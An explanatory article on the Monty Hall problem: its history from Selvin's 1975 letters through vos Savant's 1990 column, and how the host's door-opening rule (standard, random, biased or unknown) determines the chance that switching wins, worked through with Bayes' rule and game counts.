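# The Monty Hall problem and its many-door variants: how the host's rule for opening doors determines the answer

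## What is the Monty Hall problem, and what does its usual wording leave out?

The Monty Hall problem is a probability puzzle set on a television game show. There is a car behind one of three closed doors and a goat behind each of the other two. A contestant who wants the car chooses a door. The host then opens one of the other doors, reveals a goat, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining closed door. The accepted answer is that switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three, though most people think it makes no difference. This answer holds only if the host follows a particular rule, and the best-known version of the puzzle omits most of that rule. If the host follows a different rule, switching can make no difference or even lower the chance of winning, although the contestant sees the same door opened and the same goat.

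The puzzle takes its name from Monty Hall, the Canadian host of *Let's Make a Deal*, which American networks broadcast from 1963.

### From Selvin's boxes to vos Savant's doors

The famous wording appeared on 9 September 1990 in Marilyn vos Savant's weekly question-and-answer column in *Parade*, an American Sunday magazine. *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (Gill, 2010) reproduces it. You are on a game show and can choose one of three doors. There is a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others. You pick a door, "say No. 1", and the host, who knows what is behind each door, opens another, "say No. 3, which has a goat". The host then asks if you want No. 2. "Is it to your advantage to switch your choice?" Vos Savant answered that it is.

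The question came from a reader, Craig F. Whitaker of Columbia, Maryland, but vos Savant put it in her own words. In his letter, which Gill quotes in the encyclopedia entry *Monty hall problem*, Whitaker compared a host who knows what is behind the doors with one who does not, and found that switching helps in one situation and gains nothing in the other. The printed version kept only the host who knows. Whitaker's own wording did not become public until 2010.

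Fifteen years before the puzzle appeared in *Parade*, the biostatistician Steve Selvin of the University of California, Berkeley, sent much the same puzzle to *The American Statistician* as a comic script. *All of Monty* (Zayana and Boyer, 2023) reprints his letter of February 1975. A host called "Monte Hall" has three boxes, one of which contains the keys to a new Lincoln Continental. The contestant takes box B, and the host raises his bid for it from $100 to $500. The host then opens box A, which is empty, says that box B's chance of holding the keys has risen to 1/2, and bids $1,000. The contestant turns down the money and proposes to trade box B for box C, although nobody has offered a switch.

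Several readers told Selvin that his answer was wrong. In a second letter that August, *On the Monty Hall Problem*, Selvin (1975) named the puzzle and stated the assumptions behind his solution, which were that Hall knows which box holds the keys and that, when he could open either of two boxes without exposing them, "he chooses between them at random". Selvin credited a correspondent, Benjamin King, with pointing out that such assumptions about Hall's behaviour are critical. Later commentators have tended to date that insight to the early 1990s, some sixteen years too late. The underlying problem is older than Selvin's letters. Utah State University's *The Monty Hall Problem* lists versions by Martin Gardner in 1959, Frederick Mosteller in 1965 and John Maynard Smith in 1968, none about a game show.

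Selvin's letters stayed among specialists, but vos Savant's column reached the general public. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991), on the front page of the *New York Times*, reported her estimate that she had received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing with her and close to 1,000 signed by people with PhDs. *The Monty Hall Problem* (d'Pug) reprints her columns, including a follow-up in which she said that 92% of letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities opposed her answer. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, wrote that once one door is shown to be a loser, each of the other two must have a chance of 1/2, because neither "has any reason to be more likely". Sachs later withdrew the objection and apologised.

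### What the wording leaves open

Sachs had reasoned incorrectly, but the question also has a gap. The printed text describes a single occasion, on which the contestant picks door 1, the host reveals a goat behind door 3, and the contestant is offered door 2. It doesn't say what the host would have done had the car been somewhere else. In *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, Mueser and Granberg (1999) trace the difficulty to this omission. The right answer depends on how the host decides what to do, but a reader can make sense of that only through "events that do not occur in the narrative". The printed text leaves out five things about the host and the game.

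- **How the car got where it is.** Nothing in the text makes the three doors equally likely. A stage crew tired of pushing cars might favour the nearest one.
- **Whether the host had to open a door.** He might have been free to let the first choice stand.
- **Whether he could have shown the car.** He knows where it is, but a host who knows can still pick a door at random, a possibility that Weiner (1995), in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*, credits to a correspondent.
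- **How he chooses between two goats.** If the contestant's door hides the car, both other doors are safe to open. He might toss a coin, or he might always take the one nearer to him.
- **Whether he always offers a switch.** Weiner, as host, would make the offer only to contestants who had already found the car.

Writers disagree about how much of this a sensible reader fills in without help. Gill thinks everyone agrees that the story implies a host who can and will open another door to reveal a goat. Gill regards the first and fourth items, the random placing of the car and the random choice between goats, as additions by later writers. Mueser and Granberg count all five as unspecified. Vos Savant took the most relaxed view. Her original answer included a million-door version in which the host "will always avoid the one with the prize". In a later column, she said the most significant condition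 was that the host "always opens a losing door on purpose". Replying to academic critics in 1991, she described the host as "an agent of chance who always opens a losing door" and offers the switch.

Mueser and Granberg object that nobody could have inferred all that from the question, and they are right about the text. The million doors appear only in vos Savant's answer, and even there the host is not required to offer a switch. Vos Savant conceded the ambiguity to Tierney but called it minor, and added, fairly, that her critics had hardly ever raised it. Sachs's argument is wrong even if the host follows every rule vos Savant had in mind, so the ambiguity does not justify it.

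### What Hall did on the show

Hall denied that contestants on his show could switch boxes. In a letter to Selvin of 12 May 1975, he agreed that the contestant's own box stays at one chance in three after another box proves empty. But he wrote that "the big hole in your argument" was that after the first box turns out empty, "the contestant cannot exchange his box". The full text, on the page *The Monty Hall Problem* on the official *Let's Make a Deal* site, ends by warning Selvin that the same would apply to him: "no trading boxes after the selection". Hall's account conflicts with one defence of the usual wording, which is that readers already knew the show's rules. According to Chance's *Monty Hall and the 'Leibniz Illusion'*, an article in a statistics magazine, most of vos Savant's readers knew the game well and found its rules "crystal clear", including the final choice between sticking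 and switching.

Hall did offer contestants cash for their door. He told Tierney in 1991 that once contestants saw that another door hid no prize, they thought their own odds had risen to 1 in 2 and so "hated to give up the door no matter how much money I offered". Selvin's script, in which the host keeps raising his cash offer, is closer to the programme in this respect than the *Parade* version.

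Tierney went to Hall's house in Beverly Hills that July and played the game at the dining table with miniature cardboard doors. For twenty rounds, Hall opened a losing door and let Tierney decide whether to switch. Tierney won four cars in the ten rounds when he stayed and eight in the ten when he switched. Hall then read vos Savant's column, noticed the loophole and asked for more rounds. Tierney picked door 1, and Hall immediately opened it to show a goat. Tierney protested that Hall hadn't opened another door or offered him a switch. "Where does it say I have to let you switch every time?" Hall asked. From then on, Hall offered a switch only when Tierney had picked the car, once offering him up to $5,000 not to switch. Tierney switched each time and lost.

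Tierney wrote that on the real show Hall could choose whether to offer a switch, and usually didn't. According to the 1975 letter, contestants were never allowed to switch. Contestants couldn't count on the offer under either account. Hall advised switching if the host must always open a door and make the offer, and otherwise being wary, because "it all depends on his mood."

### The standard assumptions

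Writers who want a single answer fill the five gaps with assumptions. The car is equally likely to be behind each door. The host knows where it is and always opens an unpicked door that hides a goat. If the contestant's first pick hides the car, the host opens either of the two goat doors with equal probability. He always offers the switch. A host who follows these rules is called the *standard host*.

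The contestant also has to know the host's rule. Zayana and Boyer make the outcome depend both on the presenter's disposition and on what the contestant knows of it. Someone who faces a standard host but suspects a trick has different evidence from someone who knows the host is following the standard rule.

Gill is wary of the random choices in this list. In Gill's view, treating every unstated probability as equal is a bad habit in applied statistics and has done harm in court. Yet Gill grants that the assumptions need almost no further justification if probability measures a person's own uncertainty. A contestant who knows nothing of the host's habits then has no reason to treat door 2 differently from door 3, and the word "say" before each door number suggests that the numbers do not matter. If probability is instead a long-run frequency, it cannot be worked out from ignorance, and somebody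 has to find out how the host really behaves.

### Bayes' rule

Calculating a contestant's chances from the host's rule requires one piece of probability theory, which can be introduced with the example of a wet street. Suppose someone looks out in the morning and finds the street wet. Either it rained in the night, or the night was dry and the town's water cart came by. The forecast had given a 3 in 10 chance of rain. The *prior probabilities*, which are the probabilities before the evidence comes in, are therefore 3/10 for rain and 7/10 for a dry night.

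The next step is to find each hypothesis's *likelihood*, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Rain would certainly have left the street wet, so its likelihood is 1. The cart goes out on one dry night in seven, so the likelihood for a dry night is 1/7. The likelihoods need not add up to 1, because each assumes a different hypothesis.

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines the two: *multiply each prior by its likelihood, then rescale to add up to 1*. For rain the product is 3/10 × 1 = 3/10. For a dry night it is 7/10 × 1/7 = 1/10. The products total 4/10, and dividing each by that total gives 3/4 for rain and 1/4 for a dry night. These are the *posterior probabilities*. In symbols, with P(H | E) for the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E:

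P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses)

Using odds is quicker when there are only two hypotheses. The prior odds of rain are 3 to 7, and the evidence is 7 times as likely with rain than without it, so the posterior odds are 3 × 7 to 7, or 3 to 1.

The wet street was evidence for rain because rain made a wet street more likely, a principle that Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, calls the law of likelihood. If the cart instead washes the street every night, both likelihoods are 1, and the probability of rain stays at 3/10. If the town has no cart, a wet street makes rain certain. The street looks the same in all three cases, but the probability of rain depends on the cart's timetable. The IMA's *Don't Switch! Why Mathematicians' Answer to the Monty Hall Problem is Wrong*, an article from a British mathematical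 institute, recommends Bayes' theorem partly because "it forces us to be explicit about our assumptions", which here concern the cart and in the game show concern the host.

### The host's rule as a table

An *opening protocol* is the host's complete rule: for each place the car might be, the probability of each thing he might do. Mueser and Granberg write the entries as pᵢⱼ, the probability that the host opens door j when the car is behind door i, with j = 0 if he opens none. Laid out as a table, the protocol has a row for each place the car may be and a column for each action. This is the standard host's, for a contestant who has picked door 1:

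| Car behind | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 | Host opens no door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Door 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1, because the host must take one of the listed actions. The columns need not add up to 1, because each column contains likelihoods, the probabilities of one action under each hypothesis about the car. The priors p₁, p₂ and p₃, which describe how the car was placed, are not in the table.

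Most of the standard assumptions correspond to particular cells in the table. The two halves in the top row mean that the host chooses at random between two goats. The zeros where the car's door and the opened door coincide mean that he never exposes the car. A host who might expose it would have positive numbers there, but once a door has opened on a goat, the contestant can rule out the row for that door whatever number the cell held. The zeros in the last column mean that the host always opens a door. The offer to switch needs no separate column if it always follows an opened door, but a host who sometimes showed a goat without offering a switch would need separate columns for the two cases.

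The question in *Parade* gives very little of the information in this table. Mueser and Granberg show that, after a first pick of door 1, a goat behind door 3 implies by itself only that p₁p₁₃ + p₂p₂₃ is greater than zero. This means there was some chance that the car would be behind door 1 or door 2 and that the host would then open door 3. Any set of priors and any protocol that meet this condition could have produced the scene, so Zayana and Boyer count infinitely many possible answers, whereas Selvin's script had only two, 1/3 and 1/2.

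## Why does switching win two times in three, but only half the time if the host opens a door by accident?

Suppose the contestant has picked door 1 and the host has opened door 3, which has a goat behind it. Most people reason as Sachs did, that the two remaining doors must now each have a 1/2 chance. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, the philosophers Fallis and Lewis break that reasoning into steps: give every door its prior probability, remove any door the evidence rules out, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. This procedure leaves out the likelihoods, which the contestant also needs. These are the probabilities that the host would open door 3 if the car is behind door 1 and if it is behind door 2. For the standard host, the second probability is twice the first.

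### The standard host

The likelihoods come from the door 3 column of the standard host's protocol. The host opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and 0 if it is behind door 3. If the car is behind door 2, the probability is 1, because door 3 is the only one he may open. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the car is behind each door.

| Car behind | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
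|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives the last column. Sticking with door 1 wins with probability 1/3, and switching to door 2 wins with probability 2/3. As Gill points out, the posterior odds equal the ratio of the likelihoods because the priors are equal, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of door 2 over door 1.

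The same answer comes from counting games. Let the contestant pick door 1 in 300 games, with the car behind each door in exactly 100 of them. (A real run of 300 would stray a little from these round numbers.)

| Car behind | Host opens door 2, goat | Host opens door 3, goat |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Door 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 150 |

The right-hand column shows the 150 games in which the host opens door 3. The car is behind door 2 in 100 of those and behind door 1 in 50, so switching wins twice as often as sticking. The same is true in the left-hand column, where the host opens door 2 and switching means taking door 3.

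The table shows two chances of winning by switching. The *overall chance* averages over everything the host might do, and a contestant who always switches wins 200 games out of 300. The *conditional chance* depends on what the host did in a particular game. If the host opened door 3, it is 100 out of 150. Both chances are 2/3 with the standard host, but they can differ with other hosts.

### The random host

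A *random host* opens one of the two unpicked doors without regard to where the car is, so he might have exposed it. The best-known example is the "Monty Fall" problem, which the University of Toronto statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal presents alongside the original in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (2008). In this version, a banana peel makes the host slip, and he "accidentally pushes open another door". Rosenthal adds that this door "just happens not to contain the car".

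The contestant has seen the host open door 3 and reveal a goat. The standard host always reveals a goat, so seeing one adds nothing to knowing which door he opened. The random host could have revealed the car, so the likelihoods must include the chance of seeing a goat. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time and always reveals a goat there, so the likelihood is 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, the likelihood is 1/2 for the same reason, whereas for the standard host it was 1. If the car is behind door 3, the likelihood is 0, because opening that door would reveal the car. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/6, 1/6 and 0, which rescale to posteriors of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so switching and staying are equally likely to win.

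Another 300 games, again with door 1 as the first pick, divide like this:

| Car behind | Host opens door 2, goat | Host opens door 3, goat | Host exposes the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Door 3 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the 100 games where the host opens door 3 and reveals a goat, the car is behind door 1 as often as behind door 2, so switching wins half of them. Fallis and Lewis note that a contestant who always switches with a random host wins only a third of all games. Sticking also wins a third, and in the remaining third the host reveals the car before the contestant can decide whether to switch.

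Rosenthal reaches 1/2 with likelihoods of 1, 1 and 0. He takes it as given that the host fell against door 3 and asks only how probable it was that no car stood there. That leaves out a factor of 1/2 from both of the first two likelihoods, and a common factor disappears in the rescaling. The accident need not even be evenly balanced. If the stage slopes so that the host falls against door 3 nine times in ten, wherever the car is, the likelihoods are 9/10, 9/10 and 0, and the answer is still 1/2. (A favourite door does matter when the host always avoids the car, as the next section explains.)

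Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, work through both games in a notation close to a computer program. They list the possibilities with their probabilities, cross out those that conflict with the evidence at a step called "observe", and rescale the rest at the end. In the original game, half of the total probability remains after the crossing out, matching the 150 games out of 300. In the Monty Fall game, two thirds remains, because they follow Rosenthal in treating the door as given. If they had also left the choice of door to chance, a third would have remained, matching the 100 games out of 300, and the posteriors would have been the same.

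### Where the missing games went

The top rows of the two counts are identical because when the first pick hides the car, a case called a *match* from here on, both other doors hide goats and the host cannot reveal the car. All 100 games in which the random host reveals the car therefore come from the 200 in which the first pick was wrong. Switching would have won all 100 with the standard host. Excluding these games cuts the wins for switching from 200 to 100 and leaves the wins for sticking at 100, so each strategy wins half of the remaining games.

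Weiner restores those games by changing the random host's rule. His correspondent Patrick LoPresti had listed six equally likely cases for a host who picks a door at random, two for each place the car might be. He removed the two in which the host reveals the car, which left two wins for switching and two for sticking. Weiner then imagined that whenever the host is about to reveal the car, he opens the other door instead. Both removed cases then count as wins for switching, which wins four cases out of six. In 50 of the 300 games counted, the car was behind door 2 and the random host opened door 2. If he opens door 3 instead in those 50, he opens door 3 in all 100 games with the car behind door 2, as the standard host does.

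A contestant who sees door 3 open to reveal a goat cannot tell whether the host meant to open it all along or switched to it at the last second, so the scene looks the same with either host. But the contestant's probability depends on all the games that would have led to this scene. With the random host, these don't include the 50 games in which the standard host would have switched to door 3 to avoid revealing the car. Across both doors, seeing a goat rules out the 100 games in which the random host reveals the car. The first pick was wrong in all of those games, so the share in which it was right rises from 100 in 300 to 100 in 200.

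It may still seem odd that door 1's chance of having the car can rise when the host was never going to open that door. Fallis and Lewis point out that if one possible result would lower a probability, the other has to raise it. A random host exposes the car a third of the time, and door 1's chance drops from 1/3 to 0. The other two thirds of the time he reveals a goat, and the chance rises to 1/2. The average is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as before he opened a door. The standard host always reveals a goat, so seeing one cannot raise door 1's chance, because there is no other result that would lower it.

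Their everyday example is a set of lost keys, which might be in your pockets, in your backpack or out in the car. You are too tired to walk to the car. If your pockets are empty, the keys are more likely to be in the backpack, but also more likely to be in the car, even though you could not have searched there. You didn't know where the keys were when you chose where to look, so the failed search counts equally in favour of both remaining places.

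Morton (2010), in *Prize insights in probability, and one goat of a recycled error*, works out the exact condition for the first pick's probability to stay where it was after a goat appears. *A goat must be equally likely to appear whether or not the first pick is right.* The standard host meets the condition, because he reveals a goat with probability 1 in both cases. The random host reveals one with probability 1 after a match but only 1/2 after a wrong pick. Putting those figures into Bayes' rule gives:

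P(match | goat) = (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2

With a single car, the host is certain to reveal a goat if the player's first pick is right, so Morton's condition holds only if the host reveals a goat every time. The condition covers just the fact that a goat appeared. If the host favours one of the two other doors, which door the goat appeared behind can be further evidence.

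Morton's review of a book on the problem by the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse shows how easy this point is to forget. Rosenhouse explains the random host correctly in an early chapter. But when he later discusses a version with more doors and several cars, in which the host again opens a door at random, he writes that the first pick's chance "will not change regardless of what Monty reveals". Morton traces this mistake to an earlier paper that seems to have been written with a different kind of host in mind.

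Di Lavore and colleagues make a smaller mistake about the Monty Fall game when they write that the player "gets no additional information". By their own calculation, the probability that the first pick is right rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the player has learned something. Their conclusion that switching is pointless still holds, because the player has no evidence favouring one closed door over the other.

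### Why the host's intention matters

Vos Savant returned to the puzzle in her column of 26 November 2006, answering a question about a host who has forgotten which door hides the car. He opens door 3 and finds a goat. She replied that with a clueless host it makes no difference whether the contestant stays or switches, and added, "If he knows, switch." *Did Marilyn Vos Savant Goof This Week?* (Dr. Ron, 2006), a company blog post from the same week, reprints the column.

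This is good advice for the hosts she had in mind, but it can suggest that the host's knowledge affects the odds by itself. Knowledge matters because it lets him avoid the car. Avoiding the car changes one likelihood, raising the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2 from 1/2 to 1.

LoPresti's host knows where the car is but doesn't use that knowledge, so the likelihoods are the same as in the banana peel case and switching gains nothing. A host can also produce the standard likelihoods without knowing where the car is, if an electric lock holds the car's door shut. Out of the contestant's sight, he tries one of the two unpicked doors at random, and if it won't open, he tries the other. He always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and opens it half the time when the car is behind door 1. Switching therefore wins two times in three, even though he knows no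 more about where the car is than the host who said a prayer.

A contestant who knows the probabilities in the host's opening protocol can therefore ignore what the host was thinking. If the contestant doesn't know them, the host's state of mind is evidence of what they are. For example, a host who looks worried probably had no way to be sure of avoiding the car.

### Rosenthal's proportionality principle

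Rosenthal offers a rule, which he calls the *proportionality principle*, for handling all such variants without using Bayes' theorem in full. If several alternatives are equally likely and someone then observes an event, each alternative's updated probability is proportional to the probability that the event would have occurred under that alternative.

His first example has two sisters, Alice and Betty, who are equally likely to be in the shower. Alice always sings there, and Betty sings there a quarter of the time. If the sister in the shower is singing, the likelihoods are 1 for Alice and 1/4 for Betty, a ratio of 4 to 1, so the probability that it is Alice is 4/5.

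In another example, you roll a die and toss a coin as many times as the die shows, and every toss comes up heads. The probability of getting all heads is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 for rolls of 1 to 6. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give a probability of 32/63 for a roll of 1 and 1/63 for a roll of 6. The heads don't rule out any roll, so someone who only struck out impossible cases would leave all six at 1/6. People usually make the same kind of mistake about the standard host. Opening door 3 eliminates that door, but it is also evidence for door 2 over door 1, which is easy to miss because the elimination is so conspicuous.

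The principle is Bayes' rule for equal priors. Write A₁, A₂, … for the alternatives and B for the event. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(Aᵢ | B) = P(Aᵢ) × P(B | Aᵢ) ÷ P(B) = K × P(B | Aᵢ), where K = P(Aᵢ) ÷ P(B)

When the priors are equal, K is the same for every alternative, so the posteriors keep the ratios of the likelihoods. For the standard host, P(B) is 1/2 and K is 2/3, so multiplying the likelihoods of 1/2, 1 and 0 by K gives posteriors of 1/3, 2/3 and 0. For the random host, P(B) is 1/3 and K is 1, so the posteriors equal the likelihoods of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Rosenthal gives the derivation in an appendix, and *Principle of Proportionality*, a page on the mathematics site Cut the Knot, repeats it and calls the principle "an immediate consequence of Bayes' Theorem". If the car is more likely to be behind one door than another, K differs from door to door and the shortcut fails. Fallis and Lewis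 recommend the more general procedure of multiplying each likelihood by its own prior, which is needed in that case.

### Is the accident really a different puzzle?

The philosopher Christopher Pynes rejects Rosenthal's answer to the banana-peel story. In *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* (2014), he argues that the story is logically equivalent to the original puzzle, and that the contestant should switch because switching wins two times in three.

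Pynes's argument rests on Rosenthal's wording. The host pushes open "another" door, so it is never the contestant's, and the door "just happens" not to have the car behind it. Pynes concludes that the fall never reveals the prize. On this reading, the fall opens one of two losing doors if the first pick is right, and the only remaining losing door if it is wrong, just as the standard host would. Pynes therefore thinks Rosenthal's own story assumes that the host has no chance of revealing the prize, which is the assumption that produces 2/3.

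Pynes then supplies the story that Rosenthal should have told, "Monty Fall*", in which the host slips and "accidentally pushes open one of the doors". Pynes doesn't specify what is behind it. Sometimes the door reveals the prize and the game ends. Pynes calculates that the door reveals a goat with probability 1 if the first pick was right and 1/2 if it was wrong, or 2/3 overall. When a goat appears, the first pick is therefore right with probability (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2. These figures assume that the host falls against one of the two unpicked doors, although Monty Fall* lets him fall against any of the three. The answer is the same if all three doors are equally likely to open. The chance that door 3 opens and reveals a goat is then 1/3 if the prize is behind door 1, 1/3 if it is behind door 2 and 0 if it is behind door 3, so the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

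Pynes and Rosenthal therefore agree that switching wins with probability 2/3 if the host was certain to reveal a goat, and 1/2 if he revealed a goat but could have revealed the car. They disagree about which host is in the story, which depends on whether the wording guarantees a goat or leaves it to chance.

"Accidentally" and "just happens" describe luck. If a tossed coin just happens to land heads, nobody concludes that it has two heads. Rosenthal's sentence describes the outcome of one fall, but Pynes reads it as a rule about every fall. A single goat cannot show that the host had no chance of exposing the car, and the same is true of the single goat in *Parade*. Pynes's reading would also need some mechanism to push the falling host away from the car whenever the first pick is wrong, and the story, in which he slips on a banana peel, includes none. Rosenthal's 1/2 is the right answer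 to the story as he wrote it. The story is in effect Monty Fall* with the result reported, and Pynes accepts 1/2 for Monty Fall* once a goat has appeared.

In the 2006 column, the host prays and then feels relieved to find a goat, so the host clearly wasn't certain of finding one. Yet that story also ends with a goat behind a door the contestant didn't pick. If that ending were enough to make a puzzle equivalent to the original, no story about a host who reveals a goat by luck could differ from it.

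Pynes also objects to the comparison with the shower. He argues that singing is new information but a goat is not, because the contestant already knew that at least one of the unpicked doors was a loser. But the contestant did not know which one. The standard host is twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as if it is behind door 1, so his opening door 3 is evidence in the same way as the singing.

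The phrase "never reveals the prize" also needs care, because viewers may never see a host reveal the car even though he can. Suppose a television producer records 300 games with a random host and broadcasts only the 200 in which he finds a goat. Switching wins 100 of those 200. If the host instead changed doors whenever he was about to reveal the car, the producer could broadcast all 300 games, and switching would win 200. Viewers would see only goats in either series, so to know whether to switch, they would have to find out whether the games in which the host first chose the car's door were left out or he opened another door instead.

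## What if the host favours one door, or the car is likelier behind one?

A *biased host* always reveals a goat, as the standard host does, but he prefers some doors to others when both unpicked doors hide goats. His preference matters only when the contestant has picked the car, because after a wrong pick he can open only one door. A contestant who always switches still wins two games in three overall, but after a particular door has opened, the chance that switching wins can be anything from 1/2 to 1. If the car is also likelier to be behind some doors than others, that chance can fall below 1/2, and then the contestant should stay.

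### A host with a favourite door

Suppose the contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 3 and offers door 2. Let q be the probability that, in a match, the host leaves closed the door he now offers. In this case, q is the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. The likelihoods of his opening door 3 are therefore q, 1 and 0 for a car behind doors 1, 2 and 3. The priors are equal, so the odds in favour of switching are 1 to q, which gives:

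P(switching wins | host opens door 3) = 1 ÷ (1 + q)

For the standard host, q is 1/2, and the formula gives a 2/3 chance of winning by switching. If q is 0, the host never opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. If he does open door 3, the car must be behind door 2, so switching is certain to win. If q is 1, he opens door 3 whenever it hides a goat, so he is as likely to open it when the car is behind door 1 as when it is behind door 2. Switching then wins half the time.

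In two named variants, the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens a favoured door whenever he can. In Rosenthal's "Monty Crawl" problem, the host is so tired that he crawls to the lowest-numbered door he is allowed to open. If he opens door 3, the car must be behind door 2. If he opens door 2, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3. Fallis and Lewis describe a "Lazy Monty" who finds the latch on door 2 hard to work and opens that door only when he has to. Switching then wins half the time when he opens door 3 and always when he opens door 2.

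The overall chance stays at 2/3 for every such host. The table shows 300 games in which the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind each door 100 times.

| Chance that the host opens door 3 in a match | Games where door 3 opens | Switching wins | Games where door 2 opens | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monty Crawl) | 100 | 100 (all) | 200 | 100 (1/2) |
| 1/2 (standard host) | 150 | 100 (2/3) | 150 | 100 (2/3) |
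| 3/4 | 175 | 100 (4/7) | 125 | 100 (4/5) |
| 1 (Lazy Monty) | 200 | 100 (1/2) | 100 | 100 (all) |

Switching wins 200 games in every row. If the car is behind door 2, the host must open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he must open door 2, so he opens each door in 100 of the games that switching wins. His preference only affects how often he opens each door in the other 100 games, where the player's first pick is the car and switching loses.

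The algebra gives the same result. Keep q as the chance that the host opens door 3 in a match. He opens door 3 in a fraction (1 + q)/3 of all games and door 2 in the remaining (2 − q)/3. When he opens door 2, the chance that he would have left door 3 closed in a match is 1 − q, so switching wins with probability 1/(2 − q). The average over the two doors is:

(1 + q)/3 × 1/(1 + q) + (2 − q)/3 × 1/(2 − q) = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3

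Gill also concludes that no other strategy wins more often than always switching, even for a contestant who knows the host's preference exactly, because the conditional chance of winning by switching is never below 1/2. Knowing the preference would still be useful if the host offered cash, as Hall did. If the car is worth $30,000, door 2 is worth $15,000 on average after Lazy Monty opens door 3, but door 3 is worth $30,000 after he opens door 2.

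### The dispute over vos Savant's argument

The difference between the overall and the conditional chance set off a long argument among statisticians, beginning with *Let's Make a Deal* (Morgan and colleagues, 1991) in *The American Statistician*. Morgan and colleagues accepted vos Savant's advice to switch but rejected her argument, which showed that a contestant who always switches wins two games in three. They held that the answer should be the conditional chance, because the contestant decides after seeing door 3 open. They derived this chance as 1/(1 + q) and called solutions that stop at the overall chance "false".

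Lazy Monty shows that Morgan and colleagues had a point. Switching wins two thirds of all games with him, but only half of those in which he opens door 3. A contestant who has just watched him open door 3 therefore has a one-half chance of winning by switching. Fallis and Lewis note that Morgan and colleagues did accept the overall chance as a good reason to switch for a contestant who has to decide before any door opens.

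Vos Savant replied in the same journal that year. Her description of the host as "an agent of chance" implies that he chooses at random between two goats, which makes the overall and conditional chances both 2/3. Morgan and colleagues complained that she still hadn't addressed their main point, and her original argument did indeed base the contestant's decision on the overall chance without working out the conditional one.

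There is another defence of her argument, which is that the door numbers were never meant to matter. Gill (2010), in *The Three Doors Problem...-s*, reports that vos Savant said in a later column that she had been thinking of the numbers only as convenient names for the doors the contestant and host happened to choose. If "door 3" just means whichever door the host opened, the number tells the contestant nothing. (Gill adds that her various solutions don't all fit one reading, probably because the difference didn't interest her much.)

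The wording in *Parade* gives this defence some support. In *User:Martin Hogbin/Morgan Criticism*, an essay on Wikipedia, Hogbin correctly points out that Morgan and colleagues misquoted the question. The host in *Parade* opens "another door, say No. 3", but in their version he "opens No. 3", which makes the particular door look more important. Under either wording, though, a contestant in the studio can see which door is open, and one who knew that Lazy Monty disliked the latch on door 2 should take that into account.

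Hogbin answers that nobody can treat every detail in a puzzle as evidence. A host might open the leftmost door he can when the booby prizes are goats and the rightmost when they are sheep, but no solver worries about that. This answer is reasonable for a contestant who knows nothing about the host's habits. A detail matters only if it is more likely when the car is behind one door than when it is behind another, and such a contestant has no reason to think this is true of the door number.

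Richard Seymann took a more neutral position in a comment published alongside the 1991 article, writing that without a clear understanding of what the questioner intended, "there can be no single correct solution to any problem". On that view, the question Morgan and colleagues answered is one possible reading of the puzzle, but not the only one.

In a letter published in 1992, William Bell argued from symmetry. If the host chooses evenly between two goats, nothing distinguishes door 2 from door 3, so switching must have the same chance of winning whichever one he opens. The two chances average 2/3, so each is 2/3. Bell thought this was intuitively obvious and that spelling it out was a matter of taste, and he expected the longer calculation to appeal only to statisticians. His argument answers the conditional question, but the answer depends on the symmetry, which is missing with Lazy Monty.

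Selvin had already used both approaches in his two 1975 letters to the journal. His first letter grouped together the boxes the host might open. In the second, he calculated the conditional probability that the keys are in box B, given that the contestant chose B and the host opened A. According to Gill, Selvin doesn't seem to have noticed that the two solutions answer different questions.

Much of the disagreement is about what the contestant knows. If the contestant has learned that the host opens door 3 in three out of four games where the first pick is the car, they should use 1/(1 + q), which gives 4/7. A contestant who knows only that the host always shows a goat needs another way to deal with q.

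### A host whose preference is unknown

Morgan and colleagues considered this case too, and made a mistake. They treated every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely and took the plain average of the formula:

∫₀¹ 1/(1 + q) dq = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

The figure of 0.693 cannot be right, although it is close to 2/3. If every value of q is equally likely, the host is equally likely to favour door 2 or door 3, so the chance of winning by switching would also have to be 0.693 after door 2 opens. The overall chance would then be 0.693, but it is exactly 2/3 for every biased host.

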